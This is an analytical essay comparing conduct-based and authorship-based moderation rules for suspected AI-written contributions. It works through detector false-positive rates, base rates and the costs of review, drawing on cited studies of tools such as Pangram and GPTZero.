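# Judging Conduct or Banning AI Authors: Rules for Suspected AI Participants

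## Rules about conduct and rules about AI authorship

Online forums, encyclopedias, academic journals, writing contests and open-source software projects all accept contributions from people their editors and moderators have never met. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a growing number of those contributions have come wholly or partly from AI systems. Hosts can respond in two broad ways. They can judge conduct and act against spam, invented references, harassment or floods of low-effort posts, whoever sends them. Or they can exclude AI authors, however good their work. The two approaches require different evidence, and their mistakes affect different people.

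Suppose someone on a home computing forum asks why a laptop keeps dropping its wireless connection, and a new account answers. The answer is correct and fluent, but slightly generic. It goes through the usual causes in a sensible order and would fit many similar questions. Some regulars suspect that an AI wrote it, but their only evidence is the answer itself and the fact that the account is new.

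A *conduct rule* applies to what a contributor does, whether the contributor is a person or an AI. Under such a rule the answer stays up because it is correct, on topic and free of advertising. The moderator could act if the account posted two hundred such answers in an hour, or if the answer cited a manual that does not exist, and could act against a person on the same grounds. An *identity rule* applies because the author is an AI, or because moderators believe so, whatever the quality of the contribution. The moderator therefore has to work out who wrote the answer. A *labelling rule* is an identity rule whose only consequence is a visible mark or a lower ranking. The answer would stay up with a note such as "AI-generated", perhaps below the answers from people. This is milder than removal, but the moderator still has to determine who wrote the answer, and a person labelled by mistake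 looks like a cheat to readers.

Many sites combine rules about conduct with rules about AI authorship. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025. Of these platforms, 25 expressly extended their ordinary content rules to AI material, 18 asked for disclosure or applied labels, and only 5 restricted AI posts that broke no other rule. What moderators do in practice may differ from these written policies. Authorship rules can also require AI use. The Reddit community r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated images, according to *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026). A forum could also do without any rule and let readers vote poor answers down. Moderators of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, considered both that option and a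 full ban on AI text, and rejected both as flawed.

### What is forbidden, what counts as proof, and what the penalty is

A forum can decide separately what it forbids, what it accepts as proof, and what it does to offenders, but people arguing about these rules tend to treat the three questions as one. One forum might forbid all AI writing, but act only on an admission and then only delete the post. A second might forbid only unedited chatbot output, but accept a moderator's hunch as proof and close the account permanently. An innocent writer is at greater risk on the second forum, even though its ban is narrower.

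Evidence of AI authorship is either stylistic or direct. *Stylistic evidence* is an inference, by software or a person, from how a text reads. The regulars' suspicion about the wireless answer rests on this kind of evidence. *Direct evidence* is a trace that does not depend on style, such as a chatbot's preamble left in a pasted reply, an invented reference, a planted marker or an admission. An invented reference suggests AI authorship and is also bad conduct in itself, so a moderator who finds one can often act without deciding who wrote the text.

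English Wikipedia combines the two kinds of rule by prohibiting most AI writing but considering content and conduct when deciding on sanctions. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that in March 2026 the site's volunteer editors prohibited the use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to generate or rewrite articles. heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* describes exceptions for copyediting that adds no content and for translations by editors who know the other language well enough to check the result. The prohibition is an identity rule, but Wikipedia's page on writing articles with large language models adds: "More evidence than just stylistic or linguistic signs is needed to justify sanctions". It directs editors to consider whether the text complies with the core content policies and to look at the contributor's recent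 edits.

If the computing forum copied this arrangement, a moderator could not punish the new account for sounding like ChatGPT. The moderator would check the advice, find it correct, and probably leave it alone, even if an AI had written it. This kind of ban mostly catches AI text that is careless or wrong, and authors who reveal that their text is AI-written. It protects people who happen to write like a chatbot, but it also lets competent AI text through.

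### Why "AI author" is not one category

The wireless answer could have come about in at least five ways.

| How the answer came about | Ideas from | Wording from |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent finds the question and posts a reply that no person checks | AI | AI |
| A person pastes in a chatbot's reply | AI | AI |
| A person gives a chatbot the diagnosis in note form and posts its write-up | Person | AI |
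| A person writes the answer and has an AI polish or translate it | Person | Person and AI |
| A person reads a chatbot's reply and explains it in their own words | AI | Person |

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions such as posting or submitting code with little or no human review of each step. Its *operator* is the person or organisation that runs it and can answer for it. An *AI participant* is an account whose contributions come wholly or mostly from an AI, whether an agent posts them or a person pastes them in. In *AI-assisted text*, by contrast, the ideas or the draft are a person's, and an AI has edited or rewritten the wording.

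The distinction between ideas and wording matters because a text's defenders are often talking about one and its critics about the other. In August 2026 the detector Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI", and that Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, said the argument and the opinion were Druckenmiller's own. Pangram's verdict was about the wording and Gigot's defence was about the ideas, so both could be right, though Gigot produced no drafts or chat logs as evidence.

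Rajendhran and colleagues then tested detection on texts whose wording and ideas came from different sources. They had AI models write documents from full outlines of human-written texts, and Pangram 4 flagged 92 percent of the results. It also flagged 55 percent of human essays after an AI had made only minor corrections. They also asked 17 computer scientists to write 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the stories themselves. Pangram flagged 8 percent of those. A detector of wording therefore flags many people who used AI only to express or correct their own ideas, while missing most people who took their ideas from AI. The team's own tool, IdeaLens, analyzes a document's outline instead of its prose. It flagged 7 percent of the documents built on full human outlines and 68 percent of the stories built on AI outlines. These results are much closer to what an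 editor like Gigot would want, though IdeaLens still missed about a third of the stories with borrowed plots.

It is also hard to decide how much AI is too much. Only nine of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues studied defined AI-generated content. TikTok's definition covered any image, video or audio that machine learning had generated or modified, whereas Pixiv, an art site, counted only works made entirely or mostly by AI. Researchers' definitions differ too. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) uses test sets that count any human text an AI has edited as AI prose, and in the lightest case the AI had changed a median of 2 percent of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. Because the definitions differed so much, the paper does not score Pangram on edited text. Pangram 4.1's documentation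 also puts AI translations out of scope, as *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out.

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that light AI editing does not simply produce a weaker version of the changes seen in AI-generated text. Text that AI models generated from scratch had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that word use was spread more evenly across different words. When AI models edited human text, vocabulary became only slightly more varied and entropy fell. The study used openly available models, some of them small, so the exact pattern may not hold for newer systems. Still, a detector trained to recognise generated text may not recognise edited text.

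### How detectors work

A *detector* is software that estimates from a text alone whether an AI wrote it. Most commercial detectors, including Pangram and GPTZero, are trained classifiers. Their makers collect many human texts, often from before ChatGPT, and many AI texts, which they can generate on demand. They then adjust the software until it can tell the two groups apart, and they hope it will also work on new texts.

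A second family needs no such training and relies on a statistical property of the text, often its *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words. The model assigns each word a probability given the words before it. If the geometric mean of these probabilities is one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Machine prose tends to score low because language models generate words that language models rate as likely. People can write predictable prose too, and the wireless answer, which gives stock causes in their stock order, would probably score low whoever wrote it.

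More recently, a third method has become practical: asking a general-purpose AI model. Desai and colleagues gave leading models a single text and simply asked them to judge who wrote it. The best of them matched Pangram on wholly human and wholly AI documents. The models also gave reasons in ordinary language, which a moderator can at least check against the text.

The *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that a detector or judge calls AI-written. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 human answers, the rate is 1 percent. The *false negative rate* is the share of AI-written texts that it calls human-written. Most detectors produce a score, and whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold above which a text is flagged. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. Neither rate gives the probability that a flagged text is AI-written,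 which also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all contributions that are AI-written.

Some error is unavoidable whenever a person and an AI could have produced the same text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out the limit. Let *P*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) be the probability that a human source produces the text *x*, and *P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) the probability that an AI source does. Suppose that the two sources are equally common and that a perfect detector knows both numbers for every possible text. Its best policy is to name the likelier source each time, and its average error is then

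½ Σ min{*P*<sub>H</sub>(*x*), *P*<sub>A</sub>(*x*)},

which is half the overlap between the two distributions. With no overlap the detector is never wrong, and with complete overlap it does no better than a coin toss. For wholly AI-written documents of several hundred words the overlap now looks small, since the best tools in the tests by Desai and colleagues caught about 97 percent of them and flagged almost no human texts. A three-sentence forum answer gives a detector much less to work with.

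The error rates also depend on what the rule forbids. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports tests of GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT, where every flag was a mistake. Both detectors made very few mistakes when the researchers counted only "AI" verdicts. When they counted "mixed" verdicts too, Pangram's false positive rate rose sharply, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when they also accepted less confident verdicts.

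Rules about how a person used the AI are even harder to enforce with a detector. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write in an editor that logged every prompt and edit, which showed how each sentence was produced. When the rule banned any sentence that came mostly from an AI, GPTZero wrongly flagged 18 percent of the remaining sentences and Pangram 34 percent. When the rule permitted AI sentences that came from requests to polish the language, they wrongly flagged 54 and 60 percent. Dycke and colleagues counted every verdict other than "human" as a flag, which raises all these figures, but the error rates rose under the second rule because it depended on the writer's prompt, and detectors are given only the finished sentence.

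### The reasons on each side

Defenders of conduct rules argue first that the harm a post does is the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024), in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, compare a user who invents the claim that geologists say "you should eat at least one small rock per day" with a user who copies it from a chatbot. They argue that readers who do not know the source will react identically, so a platform has no reason to treat the posts differently. They reject an outright ban partly because detection was too weak to support one, though that objection is now much weaker for long, wholly AI-written text. They also object that a ban removes material that people value writing and reading, which would be true however accurate detectors became. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, likewise holds in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder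 on AI Content* that AI origin is not in itself sufficient reason to restrict expression. Another argument is that conduct rules are fairer to people whom moderators misjudge, because someone wrongly accused of inventing a manual can produce it, while few people keep records that would show they wrote a paragraph themselves.

The most practical reason for a rule against AI authorship is the time that review takes. An AI can produce the wireless answer in seconds, while a volunteer may need ten minutes to check it, and must check correct answers as carefully as wrong ones to tell them apart. Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others need not "clean up after them". Text produced with little effort breaks that contract even when much of it is good. 404 Media quotes an account of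 Wikipedia's editors "being overwhelmed" by reports about AI use in the months before the ban. Fisher and colleagues accept that a large enough volume of harmful material could in principle justify a ban, but think that conclusion is premature. A rule against AI authorship saves reviewers time only where spotting AI text is quicker than checking it, and for a short, plausible answer, spotting it may well be slower.

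Some people want human authorship for its own sake. In *There has been some recent usage of AI*, a contributor to the discussion forum The Motte describes this view and suspects that some members would resent a good AI post more than a bad one, because they had been "lured into paying attention to non-human writing". A conduct rule can't answer that complaint, because improving the post makes the offence worse. Some evidence suggests that the worry is about more than taste. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of online health communities, found that GPT-4's replies were the most likely to comply with the communities' written rules of behaviour, such as respect for anonymity. But it also warns of AI replies that conform only on the surface, and suggests tags to discourage AI replies to posts that ask for lived experience or medical expertise. Few people with a faulty laptop will care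 who explained the fix, but a patient who asks what recovery from an operation was like wants to hear from someone who has had it, which an AI reply can't offer even if it is polite, accurate and within the rules.

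## What a detector's error rate means for each kind of rule

Suppose the moderator of the computing forum runs the wireless answer through a detector, and the detector flags it. The probability that an AI wrote the answer, called the *predictive value of a flag*, depends on the base rate as well as on the detector's error rates.

### How likely a flag is to be right

Let *p* be the base rate, *t* the share of AI-written posts that the detector flags, and *f* its false positive rate. Flagged AI posts then make up a share *pt* of all posts, and flagged human posts make up a share (1 − *p*)*f*. By Bayes' rule, the predictive value is

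*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a forum receives 100,000 posts a year, 5 percent of them AI-written, and uses a detector that catches 90 percent of AI posts and has a false positive rate of 1 percent. The detector flags 4,500 of the 5,000 AI posts and 950 of the 95,000 human posts, so 83 percent of its flags are correct and about one in six is on a post written by a person. The table varies the base rate and the false positive rate while holding the catch rate at 90 percent.

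| Base rate | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 4,500 | 95 | 98% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 4,500 | about 10 | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 0.01% | 450 | about 10 | 98% |

Odds make the mental calculation easier. The odds that a flagged post is AI-written equal the odds before the flag multiplied by *t*/*f*, which is 90 for this detector. At a 5 percent base rate, a flag raises the odds from 1:19 to 90:19. If the moderator knows that half of all new accounts post AI text, the odds for the wireless answer start at 1:1 and the same flag raises them to 90:1. A flag on someone who has posted for ten years deserves much less trust, because the odds start lower.

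The percentage that many detectors display is usually not this probability. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" could be a rescaled model score, an estimate of how many sentences look AI-written, or a rank within some reference collection. Even a score that its makers calibrated as a probability reflects the base rate of the collection they used. Schnell gives the example of a detector that correctly classifies 95 percent of human texts and 95 percent of AI texts. Its flags are correct 16 percent of the time when 1 percent of essays are AI-written, and 95 percent of the time when half are.

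Base rates vary a lot, even across the open web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 percent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was about 12 percent on the most heavily linked sites and 28 percent on the least linked. A forum's share could be far from either figure.

A host that doesn't know its base rate can still calculate the maximum share of its flags that are wrong. Wrong flags can't make up more than *f*, the false positive rate, of all posts, so the share of flags that are wrong can't exceed *f* divided by the share of posts flagged. In the worked example, that maximum is 1 / 5.45, or 18 percent, close to the true 17 percent. The share can change greatly in a few years. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that GPTZero, at its strictest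 setting, flagged 0.1 to 0.3 percent of essays from before ChatGPT, all wrongly, and 29.4 percent of essays in 2025. If its false positive rate stayed at or below 0.3 percent, at most about 1 percent of the 2025 flags were wrong.

### What happens to people who write a lot

A low error rate per post can still be a high risk per person. If each of an honest writer's *n* posts has an independent chance *f* of a wrong flag, the chance of at least one is

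1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Someone who writes 200 posts has an 87 percent chance of at least one wrong flag if the detector's false positive rate is 1 percent, 18 percent if it is 0.1 percent, and 2 percent if it is 0.01 percent. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (Ardito, 2023) makes the same calculation for students and finds that someone who submits 70 essays during a degree has a 50.5 percent chance of at least one wrong flag at a 1 percent rate. So a forum that scans every post and closes accounts on a single flag will mostly hurt its most active members.

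The admissions data can be used to check the formula because each applicant wrote at least five essays. At its loosest setting, GPTZero wrongly flagged 1.0 to 1.6 percent of essays in each year before ChatGPT. For five essays with independent errors, the formula predicts that 5 to 8 percent of applicants would have had at least one wrong flag. The actual figures were 4.7 to 6.8 percent, so the errors in this group were close to independent, with slight clustering.

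A detector's errors are not independent when a writer's style causes them, because the writer brings the same style to every post. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English writers with professionally edited versions. The edits raised the AI scores of some detectors and lowered those of others, although the authors and content had not changed. A writer whose habits resemble the patterns a particular detector was trained to detect may be flagged repeatedly, while a colleague is never flagged.

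Two forums with the same average false positive rate of 1 percent can therefore spread wrong flags very differently among honest writers. If everyone on the first forum has a 1 percent risk per post, then after 200 posts 87 percent of them have had at least one wrong flag, and the average is two. If 2 percent of writers on the second forum have a 50 percent risk per post and everyone else has none, the total number of wrong flags is the same, but 98 percent of writers never get one and the other 2 percent get about a hundred each. The same habits trigger all of a writer's flags, so the later ones add almost no evidence to the first, yet these writers look like obvious offenders to a moderator.

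Running a second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Visokay and colleagues combined an open model from Pangram with Binoculars, a detector based on perplexity. They did not count the commercial Pangram 4 as an independent reading, because its errors were too closely correlated with the open model's.

A higher rate for one group has a similar effect, and a good overall figure can hide it. Suppose that a tenth of the forum's posts come from people whose writing the detector mistakes for AI 5 percent of the time, while the rate for everyone else is 0.5 percent. Suppose also that 5 percent of posts in both groups are AI-written and that the detector catches 90 percent of those. The average false positive rate is just under 1 percent, and 83 percent of all flags are right. Within the smaller group, however, only 49 percent are right, compared with 90 percent elsewhere,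 so a moderator who trusts every flag because of the overall figure will be wrong about more than half of the group's flagged posts. The group also receives more than half of all wrong flags. If errors within each group are independent, an honest member of the smaller group has a 64 percent chance of at least one wrong flag after 20 posts, compared with 10 percent for other people.

### Choosing the false positive rate first

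The host partly controls the false positive rate, because raising the detector's threshold lowers it. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes that an institution first set a *policy cap*, the highest false positive rate it will accept. The institution then adjusts the threshold until the detector flags no more than that share of texts known to be human. Finally, it checks how much AI text gets through at that threshold and decides whether the detector is still worth using. This method also makes it possible to compare detectors, whose raw scores aren't comparable because a score of 0.8 can mean one thing from Pangram and another from GPTZero.

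Jabarian and Imas tried this on 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each passage they had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write a counterpart of similar length on the same topic. They tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and the open-source RoBERTa detector, trained on output from the much older GPT-2. The ranges below cover the four AI models.

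| Detector | False positive rate reached under a 0.5% cap | AI passages missed under a 0.5% cap | AI passages missed under a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.50% | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.55% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 0.50% | over 99% | over 99% |

Only Pangram met the 0.5 percent cap on false positives and remained useful. Originality.ai narrowly exceeded the cap and missed nearly a quarter of the passages by Claude Opus 4. GPTZero met it only by flagging nothing. Its false positive rate was 0.71 percent at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, evidently because the few human passages it got wrong scored as high as real AI text. GPTZero worked well under a 1 percent cap, so a small change in the cap can change which detectors seem usable.

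The team also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a *humanizer* (software that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human). At the thresholds that best separated human from AI text, GPTZero missed about half or more of the rewritten passages in most categories, while Pangram missed at most 5 percent in any category. A cap limits false accusations, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will still flag AI text rewritten to evade it.

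These results come from 2025 models and detectors, and the sample is small for such low rates. Half a percent of 1,992 passages is ten, and with ten errors the true rate could be from about 0.2 to 0.9 percent. The team also set the thresholds on the same passages they used to report the error rates. A host would need to test about 30,000 human texts without a wrong flag to show with 95 percent confidence that a detector's rate is below 0.01 percent. Half the passages were excerpts from novels published before 2000, which have little in common with forum posts. On human reviews of under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate was 1.9 percent for Amazon and 2.5 percent for restaurants, several times the cap.

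A host therefore needs to set a detector's threshold using its own kind of text. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) set several detectors to a 1 percent false positive rate on human passages in Kazakh. Those detectors then flagged 0.6 to 1.4 percent of new human passages but missed much of the AI text. The researchers also trained two detectors themselves and ran them at the default threshold. These flagged 7.6 and 9.9 percent of the human passages.

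A cap set on wholly human text also does not protect people who use AI for light editing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a test of Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts, at a threshold where neither detector flagged any original from 2013 to 2015. After an AI refined the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of them and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. Where the rules permit such editing, those flags are also false accusations.

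A cap on the false positive rate also doesn't determine what share of flags will be right. With Pangram's results under the 0.5 percent cap, about 91 percent of flags would be right on a forum where 5 percent of posts are AI-written, but only half would be right where 0.5 percent are. If 5 percent of posts are AI-written and the detector catches 90 percent of them, a host that wants 99 percent of its flags to be right needs a false positive rate of about 0.05 percent. To keep an honest member's risk of ever being wrongly flagged over 200 posts to at most 1 percent, the host needs a rate of about 0.005 percent, assuming errors are independent.

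### What each rule wrongly removes and what it misses

To compare an identity rule with a conduct rule, we need to consider whether a post is harmful as well as whether an AI wrote it. Let *h* be the harmful share of AI posts and *g* the harmful share of human posts, where a harmful post is one the forum wants to keep out, such as spam or dangerous advice. A conduct reviewer who reads a post recognises harm with probability *d*, wrongly condemns a harmless post with probability *a*, and costs *r* per post.

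The table gives each rule's errors as shares of all posts, then as counts for the same forum of 100,000 posts. In this example, half of the AI posts and 2 percent of the human posts are harmful, the detector still has *t* = 90 percent and *f* = 1 percent, and the reviewer has *d* = 80 percent and *a* = 1 percent.

| | Identity rule | Conduct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless human posts removed | (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)*f*: 931 | (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)*a*: 931 |
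| Harmless AI posts removed | *p*(1 − *h*)*t*: 2,250 | *p*(1 − *h*)*a*: 25 |
| Harmful AI posts missed | *ph*(1 − *t*): 250 | *ph*(1 − *d*): 500 |
| Harmful human posts missed | (1 − *p*)*g*(1 − *f*): 1,881 | (1 − *p*)*g*(1 − *d*): 380 |
| Posts a person must review | 0 | 100,000 |

The formulas use the simplifying assumptions that the detector is no more likely to flag harmful posts than harmless ones by the same kind of author, and that the reviewer is equally accurate on AI and human posts. With these numbers, the conduct rule makes 1,836 errors and the identity rule makes 5,312. The identity rule does worse mainly because it removes good AI posts and leaves up bad human ones. A labelling rule based on the same detector would wrongly mark the same posts, but each mistake would do less harm.

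The identity rule misses less harm than the conduct rule when

*ph*(*t* − *d*) > (1 − *p*)*g*(*d* − *f*).

This requires the detector to be better at recognising AI than the reviewer is at recognising harm, unless the reviewer catches a smaller share of harmful human posts than the detector flags by mistake. It also requires most of the harm to come from AI. At the rates above, harmful AI posts would have to outnumber harmful human posts by about eight to one.

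The identity rule wrongly removes fewer harmless posts when

*p*(1 − *h*)(*t* − *a*) < (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)(*a* − *f*).

If a detector catches AI posts more often than the reviewer condemns harmless ones, the identity rule can do better than judging conduct only if the detector wrongly flags fewer innocent people than the reviewer condemns, and if harmless AI posts are rare. Suppose the detector's false positive rate falls to 0.01 percent while the reviewer still wrongly condemns 1 percent of harmless posts. Nearly four in five AI posts would still have to be harmful before the identity rule did better.

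Better detectors solve only part of the problem. A perfect detector, with *t* = 1 and *f* = 0, would never remove a human post. It would still remove all 2,500 harmless AI posts and leave all 1,900 harmful human ones, because it sorts posts by authorship rather than harm.

Reviewing everything is expensive, though. If a wrongly removed post costs the forum *u* and a missed harmful post costs it *v*, the identity rule is better overall when the review cost exceeds the damage that review prevents:

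*r* > *u*(*W*<sub>I</sub> − *W*<sub>C</sub>) + *v*(*M*<sub>I</sub> − *M*<sub>C</sub>).

Here *W* is the share of posts a rule wrongly removes, *M* is the share of harmful posts it misses, and the subscripts stand for the identity and conduct rules. At ten minutes a post, reviewing 100,000 posts takes about 16,700 hours and avoids 3,476 errors. Full review is worthwhile only if the forum values each avoided error at nearly five hours of volunteer time, which few forums would.

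### When AI authorship is itself the harm

In a short-story contest for human writers, every AI entry breaks the rules however good it is, so *h* = 1 and there are no harmless AI entries for the identity rule to remove. If we ignore other offences (*g* = 0), the identity rule wrongly removes (1 − *p*)*f* of the entries and misses *p*(1 − *t*), while the conduct rule wrongly removes (1 − *p*)*a* and misses *p*(1 − *d*).

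The organisers could describe the offence as the conduct of passing off an AI's story as one's own. To enforce that rule, they would still have to find out who wrote the story, using the same detector or the same evidence. Then *d* = *t* and *a* = *f*, so the rules are identical, and the conduct rule gives a wrongly flagged writer no more protection than a ban on AI authors would.

The rules converge only when AI authorship itself makes a contribution unacceptable. If all the AI posts on the computing forum advertised fake repair services, *h* would also be 1, but the rules would still differ because a moderator could remove the advertisements without knowing who wrote them.

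The value of *h* also depends on who is judging. It may be low for a member who wants advice that works and close to 1 for one who wants only human company, and a better detector won't settle that disagreement.

A contest can at least limit how many human writers it wrongly flags by testing only the finalists. If 1,000 people enter and 5 percent of the stories are AI-written, testing every story with a detector that has a 0.5 percent false positive rate will flag about five human writers. Testing only 20 finalists has about a one in ten chance of flagging any human writer. The organisers also have time to ask a finalist for drafts, which they could hardly do for every entrant.

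### When checking costs more than writing

The programming site Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted, the site explained that thousands of these answers looked plausible, and that it often took expertise to recognise they were wrong. Their volume had "effectively swamped our volunteer-based quality curation infrastructure". Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT for Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes the ban as applying "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". Stack Overflow knowingly gave up good AI answers because its volunteers could not keep up with sorting them from the bad ones.

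Open-source maintainers, the people who decide which code a project accepts, make the same complaint. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of projects' AI policies, quotes one project's summary that "review is the bottleneck". *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended its bounty programme for security reports in January 2026. By July 2025, AI-generated reports had reduced the share of valid reports to about 5 percent, so a maintainer had to read about twenty to find one real bug.

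A flood also makes conduct review less effective. Suppose the forum's volunteers have 2,000 hours a year, enough to check 12,000 of the 100,000 posts. If they choose posts at random and recognise 80 percent of the harm they read, they catch less than 10 percent of all harmful posts. The identity rule catches about half. Jabarian and Imas calculated an average fee of 2.3 cents a passage for Pangram, so scanning all 100,000 posts would cost about $2,300. *After One-Click Video* (2026), an essay on video platforms, notes that automated review also costs money per item, but for text that cost is now tiny compared with the cost of a volunteer's time.

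This is a strong argument for an identity rule where volunteers are scarce and most AI contributions are bad, but it leaves out the time appeals take. The detector in the worked example wrongly flags 950 human posts. If their authors all appeal and each appeal takes half an hour, the forum needs 475 hours to hear them. AI users can also appeal, and can have a chatbot write the appeal.

A conduct rule doesn't require anyone to read every post, however. The forum could use the detector to choose which posts to check, and remove only those that a reviewer finds harmful. The volunteers would then read 5,450 flagged posts in about 900 hours. They would catch 1,815 harmful posts, compared with 192 in a random sample of the same size, and wrongly remove only 32. The identity rule catches 454 more harmful posts but wrongly removes 3,181. Checking the flagged posts is clearly better for a forum that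 cares about harm rather than authorship. People who write like a chatbot would still face more scrutiny. The forum would also need reports from readers, because checking only flagged posts would miss harmful posts that the detector labelled as human.

Projects can also choose what to read by predicting how much effort a review will take. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) tested a model on 33,707 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that AI agents had submitted. The model used simple features such as file types and the size of the change. If reviewers had time for 20 percent of the requests, the model could direct them to 69 percent of those that would take the most effort. A project could apply such a filter without asking who wrote the code, although this test covered only code from agents.

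Volume limits and sampling work well against accounts that post a lot. A moderator could sample ten of an account's 200 posts and suspend the account if at least two are harmful. If the moderator judges the posts correctly, an account would be suspended 99 percent of the time if half its posts are harmful, and less than 2 percent of the time if 2 percent are. The moderator reads ten posts instead of 200, and the result doesn't depend on the writer's style.

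Sampling accounts does little when many strangers each send one bad contribution. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI work. They came from 1,074 authors, and the median author had sent one. Even a lifetime limit of one request per author across all the projects would have stopped at most 712 of them, or 40 percent. Bans after a first offence may have kept the numbers per author down, but the pattern still counts against limits based on an account's history. A rule that relied on authors to disclose AI use would not have done much better, since only 14 percent did.

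Projects can also ask contributors to do more of the work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of reviewing code and found that they did not reject AI-written changes outright, but wanted a small, clearly explained change, evidence that it worked, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Such requirements lower *r*, and they let a reviewer turn away a submission that ignores them without having to prove who wrote it. But an AI can write explanations and tests as easily as it writes code. A person who stays around to answer questions is probably the hardest requirement to fake at scale, but it is also the most demanding one for a newcomer with a single small fix.

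The flood of submissions may already be hurting newcomers. Afroz and colleagues estimate that, across 294 open-source projects, the acceptance rate for one-time contributors' pull requests in 2025 was 18 percent lower than earlier trends predicted. The estimate doesn't show how much of the gap comes from worse submissions and how much from more suspicious reviewers. If suspicion explains part of it, honest newcomers are losing out even where no rule mentions AI.

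## How often AI-text detectors are wrong in controlled tests

By OpenAI's own figures, the free detector it released in January 2023 caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written text. The company withdrew it six months later because it was too inaccurate.

The best detectors of 2026 are far better. Given several hundred words of English, they almost never flag prose that a person wrote unaided, and they catch nearly all text that an AI wrote from a simple request. They do much worse on human writing that an AI has polished and on AI writing that someone has disguised. A forum receives all four kinds of text in unknown proportions, so good results on the two easy kinds don't reliably predict how well an identity rule will work there.

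To measure a detector's errors, researchers need texts whose authorship they know. Like the makers of detectors, they mostly use human writing from before ChatGPT and AI text generated for the purpose.

### Human writing from before ChatGPT

In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words each. The passages came from 99 well-known authors, dated from before 2022, and were split equally among blog posts, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4 percent. Sixteen of the 19 were fiction, so Originality.ai flagged about one fiction passage in ten.

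Neither Pangram nor GPTZero wrongly flagged any of the 495 passages, but if the passages were independent, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. They were not fully independent, because each of the 99 authors supplied five. If we count authors instead, as many as 3 percent of similar authors could still have a style that sets the detector off. This result is therefore consistent with a forum where 2 percent of honest writers receive all the wrong flags.

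Desai and colleagues ran Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 human-written English documents, including student essays, peer reviews, news and fiction, and it flagged none. With a sample this large, that result puts its true false positive rate on such documents below about 0.03 percent. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from before 2022, or about 0.01 percent. For long English text from before 2022, Pangram's false positive rate is low enough for most of the uses in the worked examples above.

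The figure of 9,687 leaves out some awkward cases. Desai and colleagues started with 11,689 documents labelled as human but excluded 2,002 of them when counting false positives. These included everything not in English, and web pages they suspected of containing machine translation or AI-written summaries. If those documents are counted, Pangram's false positive rate rises from zero to about 0.1 percent, and the rate for Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model in the same test, rises from 0.1 to 0.7 percent. Claude must therefore have flagged between 3 and 4 percent of the excluded documents. Many of those flags may be correct, since machine translation is a kind of AI writing. But a moderator can't exclude awkward cases in advance, and a forum with members around the world will receive many translated posts.

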